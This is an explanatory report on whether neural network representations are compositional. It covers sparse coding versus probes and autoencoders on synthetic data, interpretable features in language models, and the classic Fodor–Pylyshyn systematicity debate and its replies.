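Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested probes and autoencoders on artificial data, where they knew the correct parts. Each vector was a sum of concept directions, weighted by strengths between 0 and 1. In one setting, vectors of 47 units represented 100 concepts, with 10 active at a time. The task was to decide whether the first concept's strength was above one half.

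In training, whenever the first concept was active, the other active concepts came from the first half of the list. In the test, they came from the second half. Concepts from the second half also appeared in training, but never with the first concept, so only the combinations were new.

A linear probe can fail this kind of test even if it is perfect on the training data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues illustrate the reason with three concepts in two units. Let "black" have the direction (2, 0), "dog" (−0.5, 0.87) and "cat" (−0.5, −0.87). Training pairs "black" with "dog" and "dog" with "cat", and the test pairs "black" with "cat". To be right on every black dog, the probe has to ignore "dog", and its output is then

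strength of "black" − ½ × strength of "cat"

The second term causes no errors in training, because "cat" appears only when "black" is absent and the output should be low anyway. But if "black" has a strength of 0.7 and "cat" 0.8, the output is 0.3, and the probe wrongly classifies "black" as below one half. If the strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it misclassifies a quarter of the new pairs. The information is still present, because each pair of concepts occupies its own region of the plane and a non-linear method can separate the regions.

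Per-input sparse coding uses a list of directions, as a sparse autoencoder does, but has no trained encoder. For each vector, it sets the strength of every direction to zero, then repeatedly adjusts the strengths to reduce the reconstruction error and shrinks them towards zero until they settle. It can therefore use the directions in any combination, including one that never appeared in training.

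When Barin-Pacela and colleagues gave this method the true directions, it was about 97 per cent accurate on new combinations for every number of concepts they tried, from 50 to 10,000. When it had to learn the directions from data, it reached 92 per cent with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83 per cent for a linear probe. The autoencoders' output was not consistently better than the raw vectors.

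More data didn't help the autoencoders much. With 100 concepts, the researchers measured the correlation between the recovered and true strengths, where 1 is perfect. For sparse coding with learned directions, it rose from about 0.5 with 100 training examples to 0.98 with 1,000. Two kinds of autoencoder levelled off between 0.35 and 0.45, even with 100,000 examples, and a third fell below 0.1. On new combinations, sparse coding was 88 per cent accurate and the linear probe 68 per cent. Every autoencoder was less accurate than the probe.

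### Encoder, directions or readout

The linear probe fails because no linear readout can work for every combination. The autoencoders' failure could come from the encoder or from the learned directions. To find out which, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each autoencoder's directions and replaced its encoder with per-input coding. Recovery stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4 for most autoencoder designs, while sparse coding that learned its own directions scored between 0.75 and 0.95. They conclude that the directions are the main problem.

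The conclusion doesn't fit one design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents and sets the rest to zero. With 100 concepts, its directions were close to the true ones (average cosine 0.93), but only about half of the latents it activated were correct. Per-input coding with TopK's directions scored about 0.87, so the encoder was the larger problem in this case. The paper is inconsistent about whether TopK's directions remain accurate with thousands of concepts.

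The other designs may not have had a fair test. Two of them activated about 90 per cent of their latents when only 10 per cent of the concepts were active, so training had hardly made them sparse. Their sparsity penalty during training was a thousandth of the one used for per-input coding. The directions still limited per-input coding at the other penalties tested, but this doesn't show which directions the autoencoders would have learned under a stronger penalty.

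A more powerful encoder isn't enough to fix the problem either. In the three-concept example, adding a layer to the encoder made recovery almost perfect on familiar pairs, but the autoencoder still encoded every example of the new pair as one of the familiar pairs. Sparse coding also failed to learn the right directions once there were 5,000 concepts.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tried the methods on two small language models, using eight text-classification datasets. They trained the same kind of linear classifier on the raw activation vectors and on each method's output. Here are the average accuracies, with the corrected results for Gemma:

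| Input to the classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activation vectors | 92.21% | 95.62% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| Per-input sparse coding, learned directions | 92.38% | 95.79% |

On Gemma, sparse coding beat the autoencoder on all eight datasets and the raw vectors on six, but its average advantage over the raw vectors was less than 0.2 points. None of these datasets holds out combinations of concepts, and the researchers know of no public benchmark for language models that does. The results therefore show that sparse coding is practical on real activations, but they don't test whether it recovers parts that recombine.

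The artificial data prove that a tool can miss parts that are present and recoverable. They can't show that language models have such parts, because the experimenters built the vectors as sums.

### Latents that work in new contexts

The best evidence that autoencoders can find reusable parts in a language model comes from latents that respond in very different contexts. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. Many latents responded to the same concept in several languages. Some, including the Golden Gate Bridge latent, also responded to pictures, although the autoencoders were trained only on text. Others responded both to examples of a concept and to discussions of it, such as code with a security flaw and text about security flaws.

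These results would be hard to explain if each latent merely encoded a common combination of topic, language and style. The bridge latent also influences what the model writes.

But steering doesn't show that a direction is a basic part. The bridge latent might combine "bridge", "San Francisco" and "famous landmark", as the Einstein latent seems to combine several ideas. Strengthening a combined latent would still make the model write about the bridge. Checking that the bridge is present whenever the latent is active also can't detect absorption, in which the concept is present but its latent is inactive.

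Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that their list of features is incomplete and that they lack rigorous ways to test whether it captures the model's computation. The autoencoders accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activation vectors, leaving up to 35 per cent unexplained. In the largest autoencoder, about 65 per cent of the latents never became active in a sample of ten million tokens.

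### Days of the week on a circle

Even a perfect list of directions could misrepresent some parts, because a single concept may need more than one dimension. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature as reducible if rotating and shifting its axes can split it into two components that vary independently or are never active together. For example, latitude and longitude might vary independently, and components for different dog breeds might never be active together.

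Suppose the days of the week lie evenly spaced on a circle, with Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97). The two coordinates aren't independent, because if the first is −0.22, the second must be 0.97 or −0.97. Both are clearly nonzero for every day except Monday. Moving forward two days is a rotation of about 103 degrees from any starting day.

A sparse autoencoder could cover this plane with a few directions, but most days would then need at least two active latents. The sparsity penalty discourages activating several latents at once, so the autoencoder tends to learn many latents that point to different places around the circle. A list with one direction per concept then has separate entries for Monday and Tuesday, and their order is visible only in the angles between the directions.

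Engels and colleagues used this tendency to search for structure, grouping latents with similar directions and examining the vectors that each group reconstructed. Besides the circles for days, they found circles for months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and one for the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. They report evidence from interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B that these models use the circles to add days and months. The autoencoders had therefore captured the structure, but finding it required further analysis.

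Engels and colleagues propose keeping the sum formula but letting each feature occupy a small space instead of a single direction. The day of the week would then be one part that can combine with many others, and the seven days would be positions within that space.

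## Whether feature explanations can state compositional regularities

Suppose researchers found every feature in a language model, with no splitting or absorption, and wrote down its direction. The list might include "cats as subject", "cats as object" and "hedgehog as subject". It would describe the model's state for any sentence built from familiar pairs of noun and position. But if "hedgehog" had never been an object in training, the list would not explain how the model understands "The baby liked the hedgehog", because that requires a rule for how nouns and positions combine.

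### What a rule has to do

Such a rule has to cover every noun, not just those researchers have examined, and predict cases they held out when deriving it. The things it mentions also have to affect what the model does, because a model's vectors can contain a pattern that the model doesn't use, as with the hidden variables that Kobayashi and colleagues decoded.

A list of features does not cover or predict new cases. If each direction is a separate fact, we cannot infer one from all the others. With the tensor product formula, we can compute the direction for any noun in the object role from the noun's own vector.

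The formula also implies rules about whole sentences. In the toy example, the matrix for "cats chase dogs" had the rows (3, 1) and (4, 3), and the matrix for "dogs chase cats" had the rows (3, 2) and (4, 1). To get from one to the other, we keep the first number in each row and replace the second with the first minus the second. This gives 3 − 1 = 2 in the top row and 4 − 3 = 1 in the bottom row.

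The same operation swaps subject and object for any two nouns. "Wolves" had the vector (3, 4), so "wolves chase cats" has the rows (5, 2) and (5, 1). The operation turns these into (5, 3) and (5, 4), the code for "cats chase wolves". A network with this code could turn "John loves Mary" into "Mary loves John" for any two names. A list of directions from the network would contain the evidence for this rule, much as a table of planetary positions contains the evidence for the laws of motion, but somebody would still have to find the rule and state it.

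### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

In the classic argument that networks lack such rules, Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* compares two machines that infer A from "A and B". The first is a network in which one node stands for "A and B", another stands for A, and a connection lets the first node activate the second. To infer C from "C and D", the network needs two more nodes and another connection. The second machine writes expressions on a tape. Whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears, it writes P. This one rule covers every P and Q, including long expressions that have never appeared before, and it works because "A" is literally part of "A and B".

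Fodor and Pylyshyn call such parts constituents, and they call systems that operate on them Classical. A representation has constituents only if its parts have meanings of their own, so spreading a representation over many units doesn't give it constituents. In Olah's dense code, for example, the green square is 0110, and no part of that pattern stands for green. Describing a concept by its features doesn't give it constituents either. "Has a handle" may be one of the features of "cup", but it isn't part of "cup" in the way that the word "Mary" is part of "John loves Mary".

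One of their examples looks much like a modern list of features. It represents "John loves Mary" as the set {John-subject, loves, Mary-object}. The labels "Mary-object" and "Mary-subject" share a word, but labels don't affect how a network runs. If nothing else connects the two features, they are related only by the spelling of their labels. The same is true of two sparse autoencoder latents that a researcher has labelled "cats as subject" and "cats as object".

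The features also fail to distinguish some longer sentences. If we combine the features for "John loves Mary" and "Bill hates Sally", the resulting set fits "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" equally well. We could use more specific features, such as "John as the one who loves Mary", but 100 names and 50 verbs would require 100 × 50 × 100 = 500,000 of them, and sentences inside sentences would require far more. We could also give the features internal structure, but Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that this would bring back the Classical system that the features were supposed to replace.

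A network without constituents leaves systematicity unexplained, while a network with constituents merely implements a symbol system, so the symbols explain its thinking and the network explains only how they are implemented. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that a network can implement a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer.

Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, objects that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument proves too much. They start with networks that have one unit per concept, then claim that nothing changes if each concept is a pattern over many units. The argument would then rule out constituents in every network, including networks that implement Turing machines, but Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that those have constituents. Chalmers thinks the mistake is the step from single units to patterns. If "girl" is always the same unit, "the girl loves John" and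 "John loves the girl" activate the same units. A distributed pattern for "girl" can change with its position in the sentence, so the two sentences can have different representations.

He is right that the argument fails as written. Of course, a network that could have constituents may still not have them.

### Smolensky's coffee

In his reply, Smolensky took the features that are active for a cup with coffee in it and removed those that are also active for an empty cup. The remaining features might include a hot liquid, a burnt smell, and a brown liquid with curved sides and a curved base. They form a pattern for "coffee", but only for coffee in a cup. Doing the same with a can of coffee would leave something like burnt-smelling granules packed into a cylinder. Smolensky concluded that the pattern for "coffee" varies with its context, so treating it as a single symbol gives only an approximate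 description.

If activation vectors were exact sums of separate parts, the subtraction would give the same "coffee" vector every time. With a term for the specific pair, as in Lippl and Stachenfeld's formula for colours and shapes, it gives

vector(cup with coffee) − vector(cup) = coffee + (extra term for coffee in a cup)

Researchers can therefore check how much of a difference vector is reusable by repeating the subtraction in other contexts. A rule can refer to a large component that the results share, but if they share almost nothing, "coffee" is just a name for several unrelated patterns.

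That second case would rule out systematicity as Fodor and Pylyshyn understand it. Their principle, which Vegner and colleagues quote, is that a word must make about the same contribution to meaning in every expression where it occurs. Smolensky's tensor products come much closer to satisfying this principle, since the filler keeps one vector and only its product with the role changes.

### Parts that are not there

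But Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, first published in 1990, rejected tensor products too. They argued that the parts of a tensor product are not themselves present, and so can't cause anything. In the toy example, the network represents "cats chase dogs" with four units whose activities are 3, 1, 4 and 3. The vector for "cats", (2, 1), does not appear in these activities. The 3 in the top left is 2 from "cats" plus 1 from "dogs", but the next layer receives only the 3. On a Classical machine's tape, by contrast, the word "cats" is present whenever the sentence is, so it can cause things to happen.

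With the role vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same four activities would instead be the code for "wolves chase dogs", because the columns of the matrix are (3, 4) and (1, 3). So which nouns the activities encode depends on how later layers read them.

Van Gelder answered in 1990 that a representation can be compositional without containing the representations of its parts. He called the classical kind of compositionality, in which the whole does contain them, concatenative. Functional compositionality requires only general and reliable processes for building the whole from the parts and recovering the parts from the whole. A tensor product with linearly independent roles is functionally compositional, because the unbinding vectors can be used to recover its parts.

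This answer is incomplete. Chalmers grants that if a network always had to unpack a sentence into words before doing anything with it, it would essentially be implementing a symbol system. In 1990 he built two networks to show that unpacking isn't necessary. The first learned to compress sentences into 13 numbers and decompress them. It handled 125 active sentences, such as "John loves Michael", and their 125 passive versions. The second, trained on 75 of the pairs, learned to turn the code for an active sentence directly into the code for its passive. On the other 50 active sentences, its output always decompressed into the correct passive. Going from passive to active also worked every time.

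The perfect scores are less impressive than they look. The network had five choices for each of the three positions (subject, verb and object), so each word filled a given position in 25 of the 125 sentences. A random 75 sentences would almost certainly include some of those 25, so the test required only weak systematicity on Hadley's scale. The compressing network had also trained on all 250 sentences, so the test sentences were new only to the second network. Chalmers didn't build in an unpacking step, but the second network had a hidden layer that might have learned one.

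The subject-object swap shows the same thing without these problems. It gives the right code for any two nouns without calculating the vector for either. Unpacking is therefore unnecessary for at least some operations that depend on structure. It may still be necessary for operations that depend on which noun is present, such as recalling whether hedgehogs eat cake.

None of this persuaded supporters of the Classical view. *On being systematically connectionist*, which surveyed the networks offered as counterexamples in the early 1990s, reported no known case of a major supporter conceding in print. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* accepts that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails, but maintains that their conclusion survives the examples from Smolensky, van Gelder and Chalmers. Smolensky later proposed vectors that encode Classical trees, and Fodor (1997) replied in *Connectionism and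 the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* that this solution still didn't work.

### What editing a role can show

Researchers can now test directly whether the parts are causes by editing a model's vectors. Suppose a model's vector for "cats chase dogs" follows the tensor product formula. We could subtract the contribution of "cats as subject", add the contribution that the formula predicts for "wolves as subject", and ask the model who is chasing the dogs. If it answers "wolves", the subject's contribution affected the answer. If we had also fitted the formula without "wolves as subject", the experiment would meet all three conditions for a rule.

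Feng and Steinhardt's binding experiments come fairly close to stating a compositional regularity in terms of features, since the same tag differences work with many names and places. Griffiths and colleagues point to function vectors, which researchers extract from a model's activations while it processes a few examples of a task. Inserting the vector for "give the antonym" while the model processes a new prompt can make it produce the antonym of the word given there, so the same vector works for many words.

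Fodor and McLaughlin could reply that an edit changes the total activity, and that the new total caused the new answer. That's true, and no edit can show that a part of a tensor product is separately present. But it's not clear why a cause would have to be. A boat sailing north-east has a northward speed, even though nothing on the boat is moving due north. If we change its northward speed but not its eastward speed, it reaches a harbour to the north at a different time, and it would be strange to say that the northward speed had no effect on this.

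Edits can also show whether the sentence was about cats or wolves. Suppose we add the same pair of numbers to each column of the matrix. If the network uses the roles (1, 0) and (1, 1), this changes the object but not the subject, because the network finds the subject by subtracting one column from the other. If it uses (1, 0) and (0, 1), the edit changes both nouns. The network's answers after the edit would therefore show which roles it uses.

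So a successful edit refutes the claim that the parts can't be causes. It doesn't refute the claim that they aren't literally present, but that claim now matters much less, since it was mainly used to argue that the parts couldn't do anything. A single edit is weaker evidence if it has to be unusually large, because it may then put the model in a state that it never reaches on its own. Lindsey and colleagues sometimes needed unusually large edits when they replaced Texas with somewhere outside the United States.

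For a transformer, the worry that it merely implements a Classical system may be more serious than the worry that its representations lack parts. "Alice" and "Rome" each have their own vector, and the model retrieves these vectors through attention as needed. Griffiths and colleagues compare attention to the memory addressing of symbolic computers. This arrangement is much closer to the Classical machine with its tape than Smolensky's single code was.

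A symbolic description leaves out a lot of what the model does. It would predict the right answers for Gur-Arieh and colleagues' lists of 20 people and their attributes, but not that wrong answers about the middle of a list tend to come from neighbouring groups. It also would not predict that the variables Yang and colleagues found retain traces of the words that fill them. The vectors explain these deviations, so they help explain how the model thinks as well as how it is implemented.

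### Whether a network has to be systematic

Fodor and McLaughlin also raised an objection that no single successful network can answer. They consider it a law that people who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John", and they want to know why this has to be so. As Chalmers quotes them, someone could just as easily wire a network to represent "John loves Mary" if and only if it represented some unrelated sentence. *Systematicity redux* (2009) later defended the premise that thought is systematic and argued that any alternative to Classical systems has to account for this.

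Chalmers answers that they have chosen the wrong comparison and should ask whether brains that develop in different surroundings still become systematic. A human brain with different wiring might not be systematic either, but this doesn't make human systematicity an accident. Hadley replies similarly that some networks have whatever necessity Classical systems have. A symbol system doesn't have to be systematic either, since a programmer could give it a rule for "John loves Mary" and no rule for "Mary loves John".

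According to Chalmers, a full explanation of systematicity needs a property that makes networks systematic and an account of why development produces that property. In 1993 he thought researchers had the property but not the account of development. Training experiments have since supplied part of that account. For example, Li and Webb's work on variables and Redhardt and colleagues' work on modules tie systematicity to how varied the training data is. These regularities are conditional, and so far they come from small networks trained on artificial tasks. But unlike Fodor and McLaughlin's law, they can also predict when systematicity will fail, as it did for "jump" in SCAN.

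### Whether different networks have anything in common

A rule about compositional codes would be more useful if it held in many networks. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, give a reason to doubt that such rules exist. They compare a small network that has learned to judge 16 statements true or false, including one that dogs have fur, with a second network that has learned the same statements and one more. Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, but each weight contributes to many answers, and the two networks' weights differ throughout. Ramsey and colleagues argue that networks like these have nothing in common that can be described in terms of units and weights. If human memory works this way, they argue, then beliefs as we ordinarily understand them don't exist.

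One reply is to compare the relations between vectors instead of individual units. In the first toy example in this report, "black" was (1, 0) and "cat" was (1, 1). Another network might use (0, 1) and (−1, 1). Each of its units behaves differently from the corresponding unit in the first, but the vectors are still 45 degrees apart, and in both networks "black cat" is the sum of the two. A third network might use (2, 0) and (2, 1). The angle is now about 27 degrees, but the sum rule still holds. Networks in which "black cat" is the sum of "black" and "cat" therefore form a good kind, which we can describe without mentioning any particular unit.

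There is some evidence for such kinds in language models. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same three ways of retrieving an answer in every model family they tested, though Oh and Demberg's results suggest that details differ between families.

The reply works less well for facts stored in a network's weights, which Ramsey and colleagues had in mind. Two networks could have similar activation vectors and store the same fact in very different ways. Even within one network, a fact may not be stored as a single state. In the two-hop experiments, some models could state a fact when asked directly but couldn't use it as the second step of a chain. We ordinarily expect someone who believes that Orwell was born in 1903 to use that belief wherever it's relevant, and these models don't have a state that works like that.

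### Current positions

The strong feature hypothesis is the most ambitious version of the idea that a list of features could explain a model. It combines the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis with the claim that people can understand each direction's meaning in isolation. If it were true, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model, and safety researchers could search it for anything dangerous.

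Some of what a network does seems hard to fit into a catalogue of features. A network that has to repeat an operation three times might keep a count, but someone who didn't know which procedure used the count couldn't interpret it. A chess network might move knights correctly without explicitly representing the rule for knights, because the rule exists only in how its weights respond to a position.

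Composition may be the clearest case. In the tensor product formula, the map that turns "hedgehog" into "hedgehog as object" is a matrix. This matrix acts on features but is not a feature, so it never becomes active and would not appear in a catalogue of active directions. The strong hypothesis could include such maps, but it would then be a theory of rules as well as features.

At the other extreme, a network might have no features worth listing. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* discusses mathematical constructions in which networks pack information into the binary digits of a number and later extract it. Such a network could memorise a huge number of arbitrary facts without representing anything as a direction. These constructions usually need extremely large or small weights, which training is unlikely to produce. The post doesn't claim to have found such a code in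 a real model.

Its example of a network that multiplies two numbers is more realistic. The network has only four neurons, and it approximates the product using the sum and difference of its inputs:

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

For 3 and 2, this gives (25 − 1)/4 = 6. The network follows a simple rule, but its parts aren't the ones we would have chosen. Someone looking for one neuron that responds to x and another that responds to y would find neurons that respond to both, and might conclude that the network was disorganised. We should therefore be cautious about what we infer from a failed search for features.

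Griffiths and colleagues propose that symbols describe the problem a network solves, while vectors describe how it solves it. They borrow this distinction from the vision scientist David Marr, who illustrated it with bird flight. Aerodynamics explains why wings produce lift, and feathers and muscles explain how a bird uses them. Similarly, a grammar could describe what a language model has to compute even if nothing inside the model resembles one. They think the mechanism probably lies somewhere between a literal symbol system and no symbols at all. Some circuits in language models are consistent with this view, since they stop working after small changes in sentence structure although their components are useful in other tasks.

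McCoy and colleagues look for symbolic structure in the vectors themselves. They only need the tensor product formula to describe a network's vectors closely, so the network doesn't have to contain exact symbols.

These positions make different predictions about a model that has met "hedgehog" as a subject but not as an object:

| Position | Vector for "hedgehog as object" | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
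| Strong feature hypothesis | A sum of directions with separate meanings | Editing one of these directions has a similar effect in every sentence |
| No features | No simple relation to the vectors for familiar pairs | Success on memorised sentences, but not reliably on new ones |
| Symbols as a description of the problem | Anything that later layers can use | Mostly follows the grammar, with errors that reflect the training data |
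| Approximate symbolic structure | Close to what the formula predicts from other pairs | Little change if the predicted vector replaces the real one |

The last two positions are compatible. A model could follow the grammar because its vectors approximately follow the formula, or because another mechanism produces similar behaviour. Behavioural tests can't distinguish these possibilities. Researchers who control a model's training data could instead fit the formula to the familiar pairs, use it to predict the vector for "hedgehog as object" (if the familiar nouns determine it), and insert that vector into the model.

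A failure would be informative too. Vegner and colleagues point out that a model that behaved systematically without systematic representations would finally answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. But failing to fit one formula wouldn't show that a model lacks systematic representations, because it might be using a rule nobody had thought to test, as the multiplying network does.
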